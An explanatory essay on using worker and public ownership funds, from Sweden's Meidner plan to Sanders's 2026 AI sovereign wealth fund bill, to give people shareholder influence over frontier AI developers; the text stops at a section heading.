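# Employee and Public Ownership Funds as a Way to Influence AI Companies

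## Shares, votes and the kinds of fund

An ownership fund is a pool of company shares that one body holds on behalf of a large group of people, such as the employees of an industry, the citizens of a country or the members of a pension scheme. Several proposals would use such funds to give these groups a say over frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A worker fund holds shares collectively for employees, whose representatives run it. Sweden had a version of this, called wage-earner funds, from 1984 until a centre-right government abolished them after the 1991 election. A public fund, also called a sovereign or public wealth fund, holds shares for all citizens, and a public body runs it. Alaska has had a public fund, built from oil revenue, since 1976.

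Many supporters of an AI fund want it to pay people an income. Whether it would also give them influence over AI companies depends on what powers shareholders have.

### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and its holder has a claim on the company's profits. The directors may pay out part of the profit as a dividend. The rest stays in the business and benefits shareholders through the share price, so a company that spends everything it earns on data centres can pay no dividend for years and still have very valuable shares.

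A share usually carries a vote as well. The details depend on the state where the company filed its charter, its founding legal document. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, that state is Delaware. Under *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, a subchapter of the Delaware Code, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, as charters often do. In a company with dual-class shares, some shares carry many more votes than others, so that founders can keep control with a small part of the capital. Some companies also issue shares with no vote.

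Shareholders have a limited right to information. A shareholder with a proper purpose (one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder) may inspect certain formal records, including the bylaws, recent annual accounts, minutes of board meetings and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. The Delaware legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. The new list of records omits informal email, which shareholders had often demanded before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). A court can order a company to hand over other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

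A fund that wanted to know how a new AI model had performed in safety tests could probably obtain a summary that the board had considered before making a decision, though the company could restrict how the fund used it and redact passages unrelated to the fund's stated purpose. The fund ordinarily could not obtain raw test results that never left the research staff. Directors have much wider access to company records, so a fund's candidate who won a board seat could see far more than the fund itself.

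### What shareholders decide, and what managers decide

Shareholders' main power is to elect the board of directors. The directors then select the company's managers, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, a guide by the SEC, the US securities regulator. At the annual meeting, shareholders also vote on the choice of auditor, share-based pay plans, executive pay (in a non-binding vote) and proposals from other shareholders, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, an investor guide by FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

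A minority shareholder's influence in a board election depends on how votes are counted. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each and five board seats to fill, and a fund owns 20 of the shares. Under the ordinary Delaware rule, the candidates with the most votes win. If the other 80 shares back a common slate, the fund's candidates lose every seat 80 to 20. Some charters allow cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder cast the votes for all the seats for one candidate. The fund could then give a single candidate 100 votes. To fill all five seats, the other owners would have to spread their 400 votes over five candidates, or 80 each, so they could not keep the fund's candidate out. Under the ordinary rule, when nobody runs against the company's own candidates, they win however few votes they get, unless the company has adopted a stricter standard.

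*Directors and Officers*, another subchapter of the Delaware Code, usually lets holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Companies can limit this power by dividing the board into as many as three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the board has three equal groups, even a majority owner needs two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

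Shareholders also have to approve certain large changes. Under the Delaware Code, a merger generally needs the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. This gives a minority some power to block a merger. If the fund with 20 of the 100 shares opposes one, the merger's supporters must find 51 votes among the remaining 80. Changes to the charter normally need a majority too, but the board has to propose them first. A fund could therefore help defeat a charter change that weakened its rights, but it could not add a safety rule to the charter with its votes alone.

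The board and the managers it appoints decide almost everything else. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business and affairs, and every US state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching texts. Directors set long-term plans and hire and fire the chief executive. Courts will not second-guess a business decision that turns out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted with care and in good faith, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. Directors owe loyalty to the company and to its stockholders as a whole, so a director elected with a fund's votes could argue for the fund's view of a risky model but could not simply carry out its orders.

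At frontier developers, the decisions that matter most for AI safety are made lower still, by executives. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They share the decision afterwards with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy.

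OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was still using that framework in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how it meets AI laws in California and Europe. Shareholders do not vote on training runs, safety tests or releases under either company's procedure.

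A fund that wanted to change one of those decisions would have to work through other people, for example by helping to elect directors who could replace the chief executive or demand a stricter policy for the next model. This takes time because boards face election once a year, and between annual meetings only the board, or someone named in the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting. A new model may be in public use for months before shareholders have a vote that bears on it. Votes are therefore better suited to choosing a company's leaders and standing rules than to stopping a particular release. A large shareholder can also phone the chief executive, who has reason to listen to someone who may help decide whether they keep their job.

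### Dilution, locked shares and float

A company can issue new shares to a fund, so no existing owner has to give any up. This causes dilution, a fall in the percentage of the company that existing owners hold. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 more to a fund, the fund owns 25 of the 125 shares, or 20%. An investor who held 10 of the original shares still has 10, but their stake falls from 10% to 8%.

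If a company has *N* shares and issues *n* more to a fund, the fund owns *n* / (*N* + *n*) of the company. A 20% stake requires new shares equal to a quarter of the old total, and a 50% stake requires doubling the number of shares. In the 25-share example, if the fund pays nothing, the business is worth the same as before, so each old share loses a fifth of its value. If an outside investor had bought the 25 shares at full price, the old owners' share of the votes would have shrunk just as much, but the cash would have made up for the loss in value. The fund's stake can also be diluted. If the same company later sells another 25 shares to investors, the fund owns 25 of 150 shares, and its stake falls from 20% to under 17%.

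A company's charter caps the number of shares it can issue. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must propose an amendment and put it to a shareholder vote to raise the cap. At listed companies, the increase generally passes if more votes are cast for it than against it. A board that wanted to donate a large block of new shares might therefore need the consent of the shareholders whose percentage stakes the gift would reduce.

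Locked shares are shares that a fund may hold and vote but not sell. The SEC guide describes voting and selling as the two ways shareholders can express an opinion about a company, so a fund with locked shares can only vote. The advantage is that its trustees (the people who decide how it votes) cannot cash in the stake when the price is high, and nobody can buy them out.

Float is the part of a company's shares that investors can buy and sell on the open market. It excludes locked shares and shares that founders cannot or will not sell. A fund that buys its stake on the market has to buy from the float, but a fund that receives new shares directly does not.

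### How the funds differ

Two questions separate the proposals: how the shares arrive, and who votes them.

A fund may get shares through a levy, a compulsory and usually yearly contribution that a government sets as a percentage of profits, payroll or company value. Under the plan that Swedish trade unions proposed in the mid-1970s, companies would hand over newly issued shares each year. A government may instead impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued shares rather than cash. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed such a tax on the largest US AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies can also donate shares. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). A fund can also buy shares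 with people's savings, as pension funds already do.

The votes may go to workers' representatives, public appointees or the trustees of a pension scheme. Delaware law entitles people who hold shares on behalf of others to vote them, so a pension trustee needs no new legislation to vote. The shares may also go unvoted. Kalash favours a public stake with its votes capped or suspended, partly out of concern about a government steering AI companies as a shareholder while also regulating them and buying from them. Such a stake could be large and bring in a great deal of money while giving the public no say through its shares.

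| Fund | How the shares arrive | Who votes them |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish union plan, 1970s | Yearly levy on profits, paid in new shares | Workers' representatives |
| Swedish funds as enacted | Purchases on the market, with money from a yearly profits tax and a pension contribution | Government-appointed boards with a majority for wage earners |
| Sanders's bill | One-time tax paid in shares | Seven public appointees |
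| Passive public stake | Donation, or an exchange for public support | Nobody, or public trustees with capped votes |
| Pension fund | Purchase with members' savings | Pension trustees, or managers they appoint |
| Drivers' trust | Levy on self-driving taxi fares, part of it for a stake in the operator | Drivers, as far as the stake carries votes |

The last row is a proposal by Delilah Rothenberg, who runs a nonprofit on economic inequality, in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. Operators of self-driving cars would pay a share of their fares into a trust governed by the drivers they displace. The scheme covers only one occupation, and the taxi companies it would reach might not build frontier models, but it shows that a levy does not have to fall on profits. The Swedish rows show that the two questions can be settled separately. Between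 the union plan and the law of 1983, lawmakers replaced the handover of new shares with purchases on the stock market, and the government took over the appointment of the boards, but either change could have been made without the other.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

President Donald Trump floated the idea of a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that his administration made little progress on it but struck 30 investment deals worth $27 billion, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. It adds that in June 2026 Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would also support owning stock in AI companies. Sanders introduced his bill that month. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but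 said the broader idea of a public share in AI profits had supporters in both parties and in the industry. In a survey from around that time, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, in addition to the stake it reportedly discussed with the government. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An outside fund can generally get shares in an unlisted company only through private deals, whereas a pension scheme or public body with the money can buy listed shares on the open market.

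## The case for worker funds that grow every year

The best-known plan for worker funds began as an attempt to fix a problem with wages. LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, followed a solidaristic wage policy, which based pay on the work someone did, not on what their employer could afford. A machinist at a struggling company and a machinist at a booming one were supposed to earn about the same. The policy helped the lowest paid, but it also meant that unions at the booming company asked for less than it could have paid. The company kept the difference as extra profit instead of it going to low-paid workers elsewhere. Meidner (1978) explained in *Employee Investment Funds* that these "excess profits" grew as the wage policy succeeded.

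After LO's 1971 congress discussed the problem, the confederation asked Rudolf Meidner, a senior LO economist, to lead a study of it. His working group, which included the economist Anna Hedborg, aimed to support the wage policy, counteract the concentration of wealth among companies' existing owners, and give employees more influence over the economy. The group also accepted that its solution could not endanger full employment or investment, push up costs and prices, or create new income gaps between groups of workers.

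These limits ruled out some obvious remedies. Sharing each profitable company's profits with its own staff would have reopened the pay gaps that the unions had worked to close. A higher tax on profits would have reduced the excess, but the same owners would still have decided how to invest the rest. Meidner wanted the unions and the wider community to have a greater say in those investments.

### The Swedish plan

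Ikebe's *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (2022) reconstructs the plan from LO's reports and archives. Each year, a company would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit to a fund held for employees as a group, and keep the cash. A company with a profit of 100 million kronor would issue shares worth 20 million and still have the 20 million to spend on machinery. The plan had no time limit and no ceiling, so the fund would eventually own most of any company that stayed profitable. Meidner's group expected this to take a few decades.

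The group also decided to price the shares by the value of the company's assets, because large shareholders could easily manipulate prices on Sweden's small stock market. This choice would matter a great deal at a frontier developer whose market value was far above the value of its assets. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion in a year and has net assets of $50 billion and a market value of $500 billion. The levy entitles the fund to $2 billion of new shares, which make up almost 4% of the company if they are priced by assets but only 0.4% if they are priced by the market.

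The levy would apply to companies above a certain size, which the group put somewhere between 50 and 100 employees. Fewer than 2% of Swedish firms had 50 or more employees, but they employed about two-thirds of all firm employees. Many of the workers left out objected. In the hotel and restaurant union, 95% of members worked at firms with fewer than 20 employees. LO's 1976 congress responded by voting to set the threshold "as low as possible". The plan exempted state-owned companies and most cooperatives.

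For multinationals, the levy counted only profits made in Sweden. Lennart Nyström, an LO researcher, warned that even if the funds took over IBM's operation in Järfälla, that operation would still have to make products that worked with IBM's systems. A country that hosts only a branch of a frontier developer would probably face the same difficulty today. Its workers could come to own the branch while the parent company kept the models and decided what to train next.

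Meidner's group divided the votes between two levels. Local unions would cast the votes on the first 20% of a company's shares to reach the fund. Votes on any further shares would go to a sector fund covering the whole industry. If the funds held 30% of a company, for example, the local unions would control 20% of the company's votes and the sector fund 10%. Unions in the industry would elect about half of the sector fund's board. Unions from other industries would elect the other half, and one or two members would represent society at large. The group wanted workers to have a real say in their own workplace, but it worried about "company egoism", its term for workers putting their own firm's interests ahead of everyone else's.

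The plan also called for a law to stop companies from giving the funds shares with less voting power. This was a real concern in Sweden, where some older shares carried 1,000 times as many votes as others in the same company.

The funds had to keep their shares permanently, and individual workers could not withdraw a portion. German unions had already debated schemes that gave workers personal shares to sell after a few years. Eugen Loderer, president of the German metalworkers' union, warned that workers might sell them back to the company or to better-off colleagues, which would undo the effort to spread ownership. Meidner recalled making up his mind during a research trip in 1974, when his train stopped at Heidelberg. He and Hedborg saw an advertisement in which a bank employee had just given a beaming worker a share certificate. Hedborg asked, "is this what you want?" and Meidner said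 it was not.

The group also wanted the fund's income to pay for union education, research and cultural activities rather than individual dividends, because workers who received dividends would have a reason to vote for higher payouts. In a 1975 survey of LO members, 95% preferred collective use of the money to cash payments. Education was central to the plan because the group believed economic democracy depended on ordinary members learning enough to act as owners. By the same logic, a fund at a frontier developer could spend its income on training trustees to understand safety reports, or on independent specialists to advise them.

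LO adopted the plan in June 1976, but the funds that parliament enacted in 1983 were much weaker.

### The British and American versions

Politicians in Britain and the United States revived the idea four decades later. In September 2018 John McDonnell, the opposition Labour Party's finance spokesman, announced a plan for Inclusive Ownership Funds. Every company with more than 250 employees would transfer 1% of its shares a year to a fund for its workers until the fund held 10%, according to Clifford Chance's *Labour's inclusive ownership funds* (2018). Employees would elect the trustees, who could not sell the shares.

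Each worker could receive up to £500 a year in dividends. Any surplus would go to the Treasury for public services, although Labour redirected it to a fund for climate apprenticeships in its 2019 manifesto (Pinsent Masons, 2019). The plan would have covered an estimated 10.7 million people, or 40% of the private-sector workforce (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2018). Paying all of them the maximum would have cost about £5.35 billion a year. McDonnell expected the surplus to raise a further £2 billion or more (LabourList, *McDonnell sets out plans for staff to share ownership of large companies*, 2018).

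At a company with large dividends and few workers, the cap would have sent most of the fund's dividends to the government. If a frontier developer with 5,000 employees paid £100 million in dividends on the fund's shares, the employees could receive at most £2.5 million, and the government would get the other £97.5 million. In *Labour's inclusive ownership funds*, Clifford Chance tax lawyers Neidle and Hemsley criticised the mismatch between what the funds would cost investors and what employees would gain. The objection is weaker if the aim is influence, because the workers' trustees would vote all the shares however the dividends were divided.

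Bernie Sanders proposed a larger transfer in October 2019, while running for president. His plan covered all publicly traded US companies, as well as private companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue or assets. Each company would issue new shares worth at least 2% of the company every year to a Democratic Employee Ownership Fund. Workers would elect the fund's trustees, who could vote the shares but not sell them, as with Labour's funds.

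Truthout's *Sanders Wants to Give Workers Corporate Board Seats* quotes the plan as requiring transfers until employees owned "at least 20 percent" of the company, while the Next System Project (2019), a US group that had promoted similar funds, described 20% as a cap. Sanders said the plan would benefit 56 million workers at more than 22,000 companies. He estimated that the average worker could expect over $5,000 a year in dividends once the funds reached 20%.

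Sanders also wanted workers to elect at least 45% of each company's board directly, which Labour's fund did not offer. Together with the fund's votes as a shareholder, these seats could give the workers' side a majority. On a board of eleven, workers would elect five directors and shareholders six. If the fund used its 20% of the shares to help even one sympathetic candidate win a shareholder seat, the workers' side would hold six of the eleven seats. Under the ordinary Delaware voting rule, the fund would need other shareholders' support to do this, but with cumulative voting it could win a seat alone.

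Both later plans based the transfer on a company's shares instead of its profits. An AI company that spends heavily on computing may report a loss, and in that year it would owe the fund nothing under Meidner's levy but would still have to issue the shares under Sanders's plan.

Sanders later returned to these ideas in response to AI. In October 2025 his Senate staff published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. His proposals included profit sharing, board seats for workers and wider employee ownership, according to MeriTalk.

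### Why supporters expect the funds to work

McDonnell said that a worker fund's shares would give workers the same rights as other shareholders to influence their company's direction. Furendal and O'Neill (2022) likewise argue in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions* that Meidner's plan would redistribute power over companies' decisions as well as profits.

Supporters add that a small group already holds much of this shareholder power. The Bernie Sanders campaign's *Corporate Accountability and Democracy* cited BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three firms that invest other people's savings. Together they would have been the largest shareholder in 438 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The campaign said that fewer than 50 people at these firms decided how to vote the shares. On this view, a worker fund would bring new people into an existing system.

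None of the three plans was written for frontier developers, but the same reasoning applies to those companies. A safety regulator can enforce only the rules lawmakers have given it, and it may learn about a new danger late. A director elected with a fund's votes would see the board's papers and could raise questions that no law covers, such as whether the company spends enough on safety research. The fund could not replace the regulator, which can punish companies for breaking the law and hold all competitors to the same rules.

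It is less clear how much of this influence would come from the shares. In the first year of Sanders's plan, the fund would have about 2% of the votes, while workers might already be electing 45% of the board. A law could guarantee board seats for workers without creating a fund, as Germany's does at large companies. The shares would add votes on the remaining seats and on decisions that need shareholder approval, but the guaranteed seats would probably matter more at first. A fund like Labour's, with 10% of the shares and no guaranteed seats, would depend heavily on allies.

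Supporters also prefer a gradual transfer because it avoids a sudden shock. Furendal and O'Neill argue that Meidner's levy would have been small enough each year not to undermine the stock market in the short to medium run. Trustees would also have time to learn their job before they held a large block of votes. Share prices could still fall quickly. If a government passed a law to transfer 10% of every company over ten years, investors would know about the later transfers from the start and pay less for shares straight away. The slow schedule would spread out the change in control more than the loss to existing owners.

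A company that pays the levy in new shares does not have to sell equipment or cut its research budget. In a *Financial Times* letter quoted by the Next System Project, 82 economists, including Thomas Piketty and Mariana Mazzucato, wrote that such a fund does not reduce companies' book value or require them to pay out cash. In *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, Bruenig compares the levy to a corporate income tax that does not affect a company's cash flow. This would suit a frontier developer, which needs a lot of money for chips and data centres.

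But existing shareholders would pay through dilution, and the company could end up bearing some of the cost. If investors expected later transfers to reduce the value of their shares by a fifth, they might offer up to a fifth less per share the next time the company sold shares, so it would have to sell more to raise the same amount. Bruenig acknowledges the worry that this would discourage investment. The worry is greater for a developer that relies on new investors than for one that can pay for its data centres out of profits, which is how Meidner's companies largely paid for their expansion.

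### Which workers would have a say

A few thousand people at a frontier developer can build a product that changes the jobs of millions, so a fund's effect on the company would depend heavily on which workers chose its trustees.

Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, says the dominant AI companies should have to give all their employees a stake in the business in return for using shared infrastructure such as the electricity grid and the internet (ImpactAlpha interview, *Joseph Blasi*). He thinks the companies could easily include part-time staff, contractors and vendors too.

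Blasi also wants state and federal "permanent funds" modelled on Alaska's, which would invest in AI companies and infrastructure. The money could come from bonds, taxes on the industry's use of electricity, internet and real estate, and donations from billionaires. States would also ask AI companies to issue 1% of their equity to the funds each year as stock options. The funds would first pay retirees whose jobs AI had affected, then affected workers close to retirement, and then set up investments for young children.

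These proposals are mainly about wealth. Blasi thinks advocates are too attached to majority ownership, since even 3% of a company as large as ExxonMobil can give its workers substantial savings. He does not propose any rules for voting the permanent funds' shares. A state fund that received its yearly contribution as stock options could collect them for years without gaining any say over an AI company. An option is a right to buy a share later at a set price, and it carries no vote until its holder uses it.

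The developer's own employees are the simplest group to organise if the aim is influence. Under the rules of the Labour and Sanders plans, they would elect all the trustees. They know the company's work well, and some would notice a problem long before an outside shareholder did. Many already own shares, but their share plans often give them no formal way to influence decisions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*. *Shared Code* recommends giving a voice to staff ranging from elite engineers to product testers and support workers.

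The Collective Intelligence Project also warns that AI employees may not act in the public interest, particularly when a small number of them stand to make a lot of money. Locked shares would remove part of this conflict because the trustees could not sell the fund's stake for a profit. But the employees who elected the trustees might still own shares personally. If postponing a risky model would reduce the share price, some employees could lose far more than they would ever receive from the fund.

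Data labellers and other contractors have different interests. They help to train and test AI models, often while employed by another company. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI supply chains rely heavily on insecure data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in richer countries capture the value. A fund organised by employer would do little for these workers. A large labelling company might have to set up its own fund, but it would hold shares in the labelling company, not in the frontier developer that used its services.

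Meidner's plan had a similar gap. The Swedish funds could have ended up controlling companies with workers abroad, but Swedish unions would have chosen the trustees. To include data labellers, a law for AI companies would have to base voting rights on people's contribution to a product, whoever employed them. Blasi suggests that companies give contractors a financial stake, but voting rights would be harder to design. Lawmakers would have to decide how long someone must work on a model to qualify, and whether a large group of short-term contractors should be able to outvote the permanent staff.

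Many more people work in industries that AI products change. Sanders's 2019 plan would have required companies that automated jobs or moved them abroad to give shares to the workers who lost out, HuffPost reported. A translator replaced by an AI system would have received shares in the publisher that had employed them, but no say over the developer that built the system. The proposed drivers' trust comes closer to giving workers that say, because it would hold a stake in the company that runs the self-driving taxis.

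Another possible model is Meidner's sector funds, in which unions from outside an industry would elect about half of each fund's board. The board of an AI fund could therefore include representatives of teachers, nurses and call-centre workers. Under his rules, though, they would have no influence over the first 20% of a developer's shares, because the local unions would vote those. Lawmakers mainly concerned about AI's effects on other industries could instead give the sector fund the first votes, but the people who know the company best would then have less influence.

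Even this arrangement would leave out many people without a job. People's Policy Project's *The Labour Party's Inclusive Ownership Fund Is a Good Idea* (2018) praises Labour's plan but argues that a single national fund that also pays students, carers, disabled people and the unemployed would be better. Its argument is about income, but it also applies to votes. If voting rights depended on employment, someone who lost their job to AI could also lose their say over AI companies.

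The sociologist Walter Korpi raised a similar issue in the Swedish debate when he argued that all citizens should be able to vote for the funds' boards, as they do for members of parliament. Meidner and Hedborg disagreed because they wanted the people who did the work to control production and feared that the state would interfere. Their answer made more sense for an economy-wide plan in a country where most workers belonged to a union than it does for a frontier developer, where the people who do the work are a small and mostly well-paid group. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues count all of humanity among those with a stake in the technology.

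## The case for a public fund that votes its shares

A public fund does not have to decide which workers deserve a vote, because it holds its shares for all citizens. A retired nurse or an unemployed translator has the same claim on it as an engineer at OpenAI. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who teach law at George Washington University and UC Davis, lay out a detailed plan for such a fund in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025). Under their plan, AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 uses the same mechanism but would take half of each company.

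### The harms the tax is meant to address

Professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz start from four harms, one of which is that developers trained their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission. Lawsuits can compensate some authors, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for pirating about half a million books. But most of the training material is ordinary web content such as Reddit posts and YouTube videos, and nobody could work out what each person's posts contributed. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think similar claims by website owners could conceivably exceed a trillion dollars, which could bankrupt the industry. A public stake would give everyone some compensation without requiring anyone to prove a claim.

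The other harms are job losses, discrimination and the concentration of wealth. A public stake would give displaced workers a share of the profits from the technology that replaced them, and a few shareholders would no longer collect nearly all the gains. Dividends would not correct the biased recommendations that AI systems have made in hiring, lending and law enforcement. The plan relies on votes to address these, because directors who answered to the public could make their companies give reducing bias a higher priority.

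A fund without votes could therefore deal with much of the list. Adding dangerous capabilities to the list strengthens the case for voting, because a director who can press a company about bias can also press it about those capabilities. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that public involvement could pause or delay some kinds of development that carry large public harms. They mention this as a drawback for anyone who cares only about the pace of progress, but people worried about AI safety would probably welcome it.

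Supporters of such a fund also argue that owners have direct access to information and can act early, while regulators tend to react after the fact. But ordinary shareholders have only narrow rights to inspect company records, so the argument mainly supports a fund with seats on the board.

### Why the tax takes shares

An income tax collects nothing from a company that loses money, as fast-growing AI companies often do. In October 2024, OpenAI reportedly expected to lose roughly $5 billion. By the time such a company makes a profit, it may already dominate its market. It can issue shares much earlier, without spending cash.

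Shares also make it easier to reach tax-exempt organisations. A charity has no owners and cannot pay out profits, but the tax could apply to a for-profit company that the charity controls.

Foreign investors would also bear part of the cost. The United States cannot easily tax the wealth of a Saudi government fund, for example. But if that fund owned part of an American developer, issuing new shares to the public would dilute its stake along with everyone else's. The dilution would be the same wherever the investor lived and wherever the company booked its profits.

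A tax on an activity, such as collecting data, could reach loss-making companies and charities too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that it would give the public no say in how companies used AI, and that a high rate could raise the cost of developing AI and put American companies at a disadvantage. They accept that a tax paid in shares would also discourage some investment, but they think the financial rewards of AI are large enough for the industry to withstand it.

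Taxes paid in goods have a long history in the United States. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in empty shells, which the state used to restock its oyster beds. No court has decided whether company shares are similar enough to cash to qualify. The two professors also expect opponents to challenge the tax as an unconstitutional taking of property.

### Which companies, and which shares

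A legal definition of AI can be so narrow that companies can avoid it or so broad that it covers almost any machine. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would leave the definition to the US Treasury, which could revise it as companies found loopholes. Officials could check what a company told investors, customers and journalists about its products. Large customers would have to report their purchases, so a company that advertised its AI to clients would find it hard to claim on its tax return that it had none.

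The tax could exempt small companies, or apply only to the makers of the underlying models, not businesses that adapt them. The professors also suggest covering suppliers, such as chipmakers, that earn more than a set portion of their revenue from AI companies.

They describe three kinds of stake that a company could hand over. The simplest has the same mix of share types as the company's existing shares. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founders' shares with ten votes each. To give the public 20%, it would issue the fund 20 ordinary shares and 5 founders' shares. The fund would then have 20% of the votes, compared with about 8% if it received 25 ordinary shares instead. The founders would still have 57% of the votes and could outvote everyone else. The same 20% stake would give the fund more influence at a company with no controlling owner.

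A company could instead move its AI business into a separate entity and give the public a stake in that. This would suit a company like Google, which also earns money from advertising and other products. But the parent could shift profits out of the entity, perhaps by overcharging it for computing, and the entity would have no outside investors to object.

The remaining option is a specially written interest, with terms that might include board seats, votes and a right to profits. This looks like the best of the three for gaining influence, because even a small stake could come with a guaranteed board seat. It would also be the most complicated, since corporations and partnerships would each need their own version.

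### Why the tax comes only once

*Sharing the Algorithm* sets no tax rate. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the rate should give the public an adequate voice and enough profit to compensate workers and creators, while driving away as little private investment as possible. They do not envisage a controlling interest, so they want to levy the tax only once. Even a low yearly rate would eventually give the public control. A company that handed over 2% of itself every year would become majority publicly owned in the 35th year. Meidner's plan for Sweden used this kind of build-up to transfer control.

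Companies that entered the AI business later would contribute shares when they met the definition, and a company that left would not get its shares back.

The government could give the shares directly to citizens, who would see a clear personal benefit. But most small shareholders are passive, and millions of scattered owners would have little effect on a company. The professors therefore think a public fund with an appointed or elected board could have more influence. Their fund would not trade its shares, but it could borrow against them. They point out that public pension funds already influence companies in this way. Such funds often earn lower returns than private ones, but this does not trouble the professors, because their fund would have goals besides profit.

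Assaf Harpaz, a tax scholar at the University of Georgia, reviewed the proposal favourably in *SSRN Review & Roundup*. He suggested that it needed more detail on which companies would pay, who would benefit, and whether the United States would become less competitive if it acted alone. Sanders's bill is much more specific about which companies would pay.

### How much Sanders's bill would take

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts if training it took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved.

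The 50% rate means that the Treasury must hold half of all the company's shares immediately after the company has paid the tax. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund, bringing the total to 200, because issuing 50 would give the fund only a third of the company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, written by opponents of the bill, arrives at the same figures. An investor who owned 10% of the company would be left with 5%.

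The company would have to issue the shares even if its charter capped the number of shares at a lower level or required shareholders to approve them. It would also have to issue them in proportion to its existing classes, so the fund would hold half of the founders' high-vote class and half of the ordinary shares. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any merger that needed a majority of the outstanding stock. It could not remove a director if every other shareholder opposed it. But some shareholders never vote, so under the ordinary Delaware rule the fund could usually elect every director it nominated. In practice, the bill would probably give the public the controlling interest that *Sharing the Algorithm* tried to avoid.

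Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill anyway. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026), they say Sanders has put their idea into practice and describe the result as a public voice alongside private investors. That description greatly understates the power an owner with half the votes would have.

The fund's stake would not shrink over time, because whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has 200 shares, half of which belong to the fund, and needs to raise $40 billion. Without the matching rule, it could sell 40 new shares for $1 billion each, and the fund's stake would fall to about 42%. With the rule, investors would pay only about $800 million per share, because the company would have to give the fund a free share for each one they bought. The company would therefore have to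 sell 50 shares to raise the same amount. The fund's holding would rise in value from $100 billion to $120 billion, and the older private owners' holding would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion.

The older owners would thus lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raised. Frontier developers need a lot of outside money for chips and data centres, so this "one-time" tax could be expensive for their owners for many years.

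### Splitting companies and paying the public

A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. The AI company could not share directors or officers with a company outside the industry, enter joint ventures with one, or belong to one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's version would let the parent keep the rest of the AI company's shares, but Sanders's version apparently would not, so Google's parent Alphabet might have to sell its AI business or pass it to its own shareholders. Three months is very little time to decide which staff, data centres and software go to each company, especially when the same models run inside a search engine.

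Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, which implies that the companies covered were worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were each planning to go public at around $1 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology companies. The estimate depends on the companies keeping their value after the split and the tax.

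Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. For a $7 trillion fund, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends to cover the full amount. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call.

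A fund that had promised every American $1,000 would face the pressure for higher payouts that led Meidner's group to oppose individual dividends. That pressure could affect how the fund votes. It might hesitate to delay a profitable model, even a risky one, if the delay would reduce the next year's payments.

### Who would vote the public's shares

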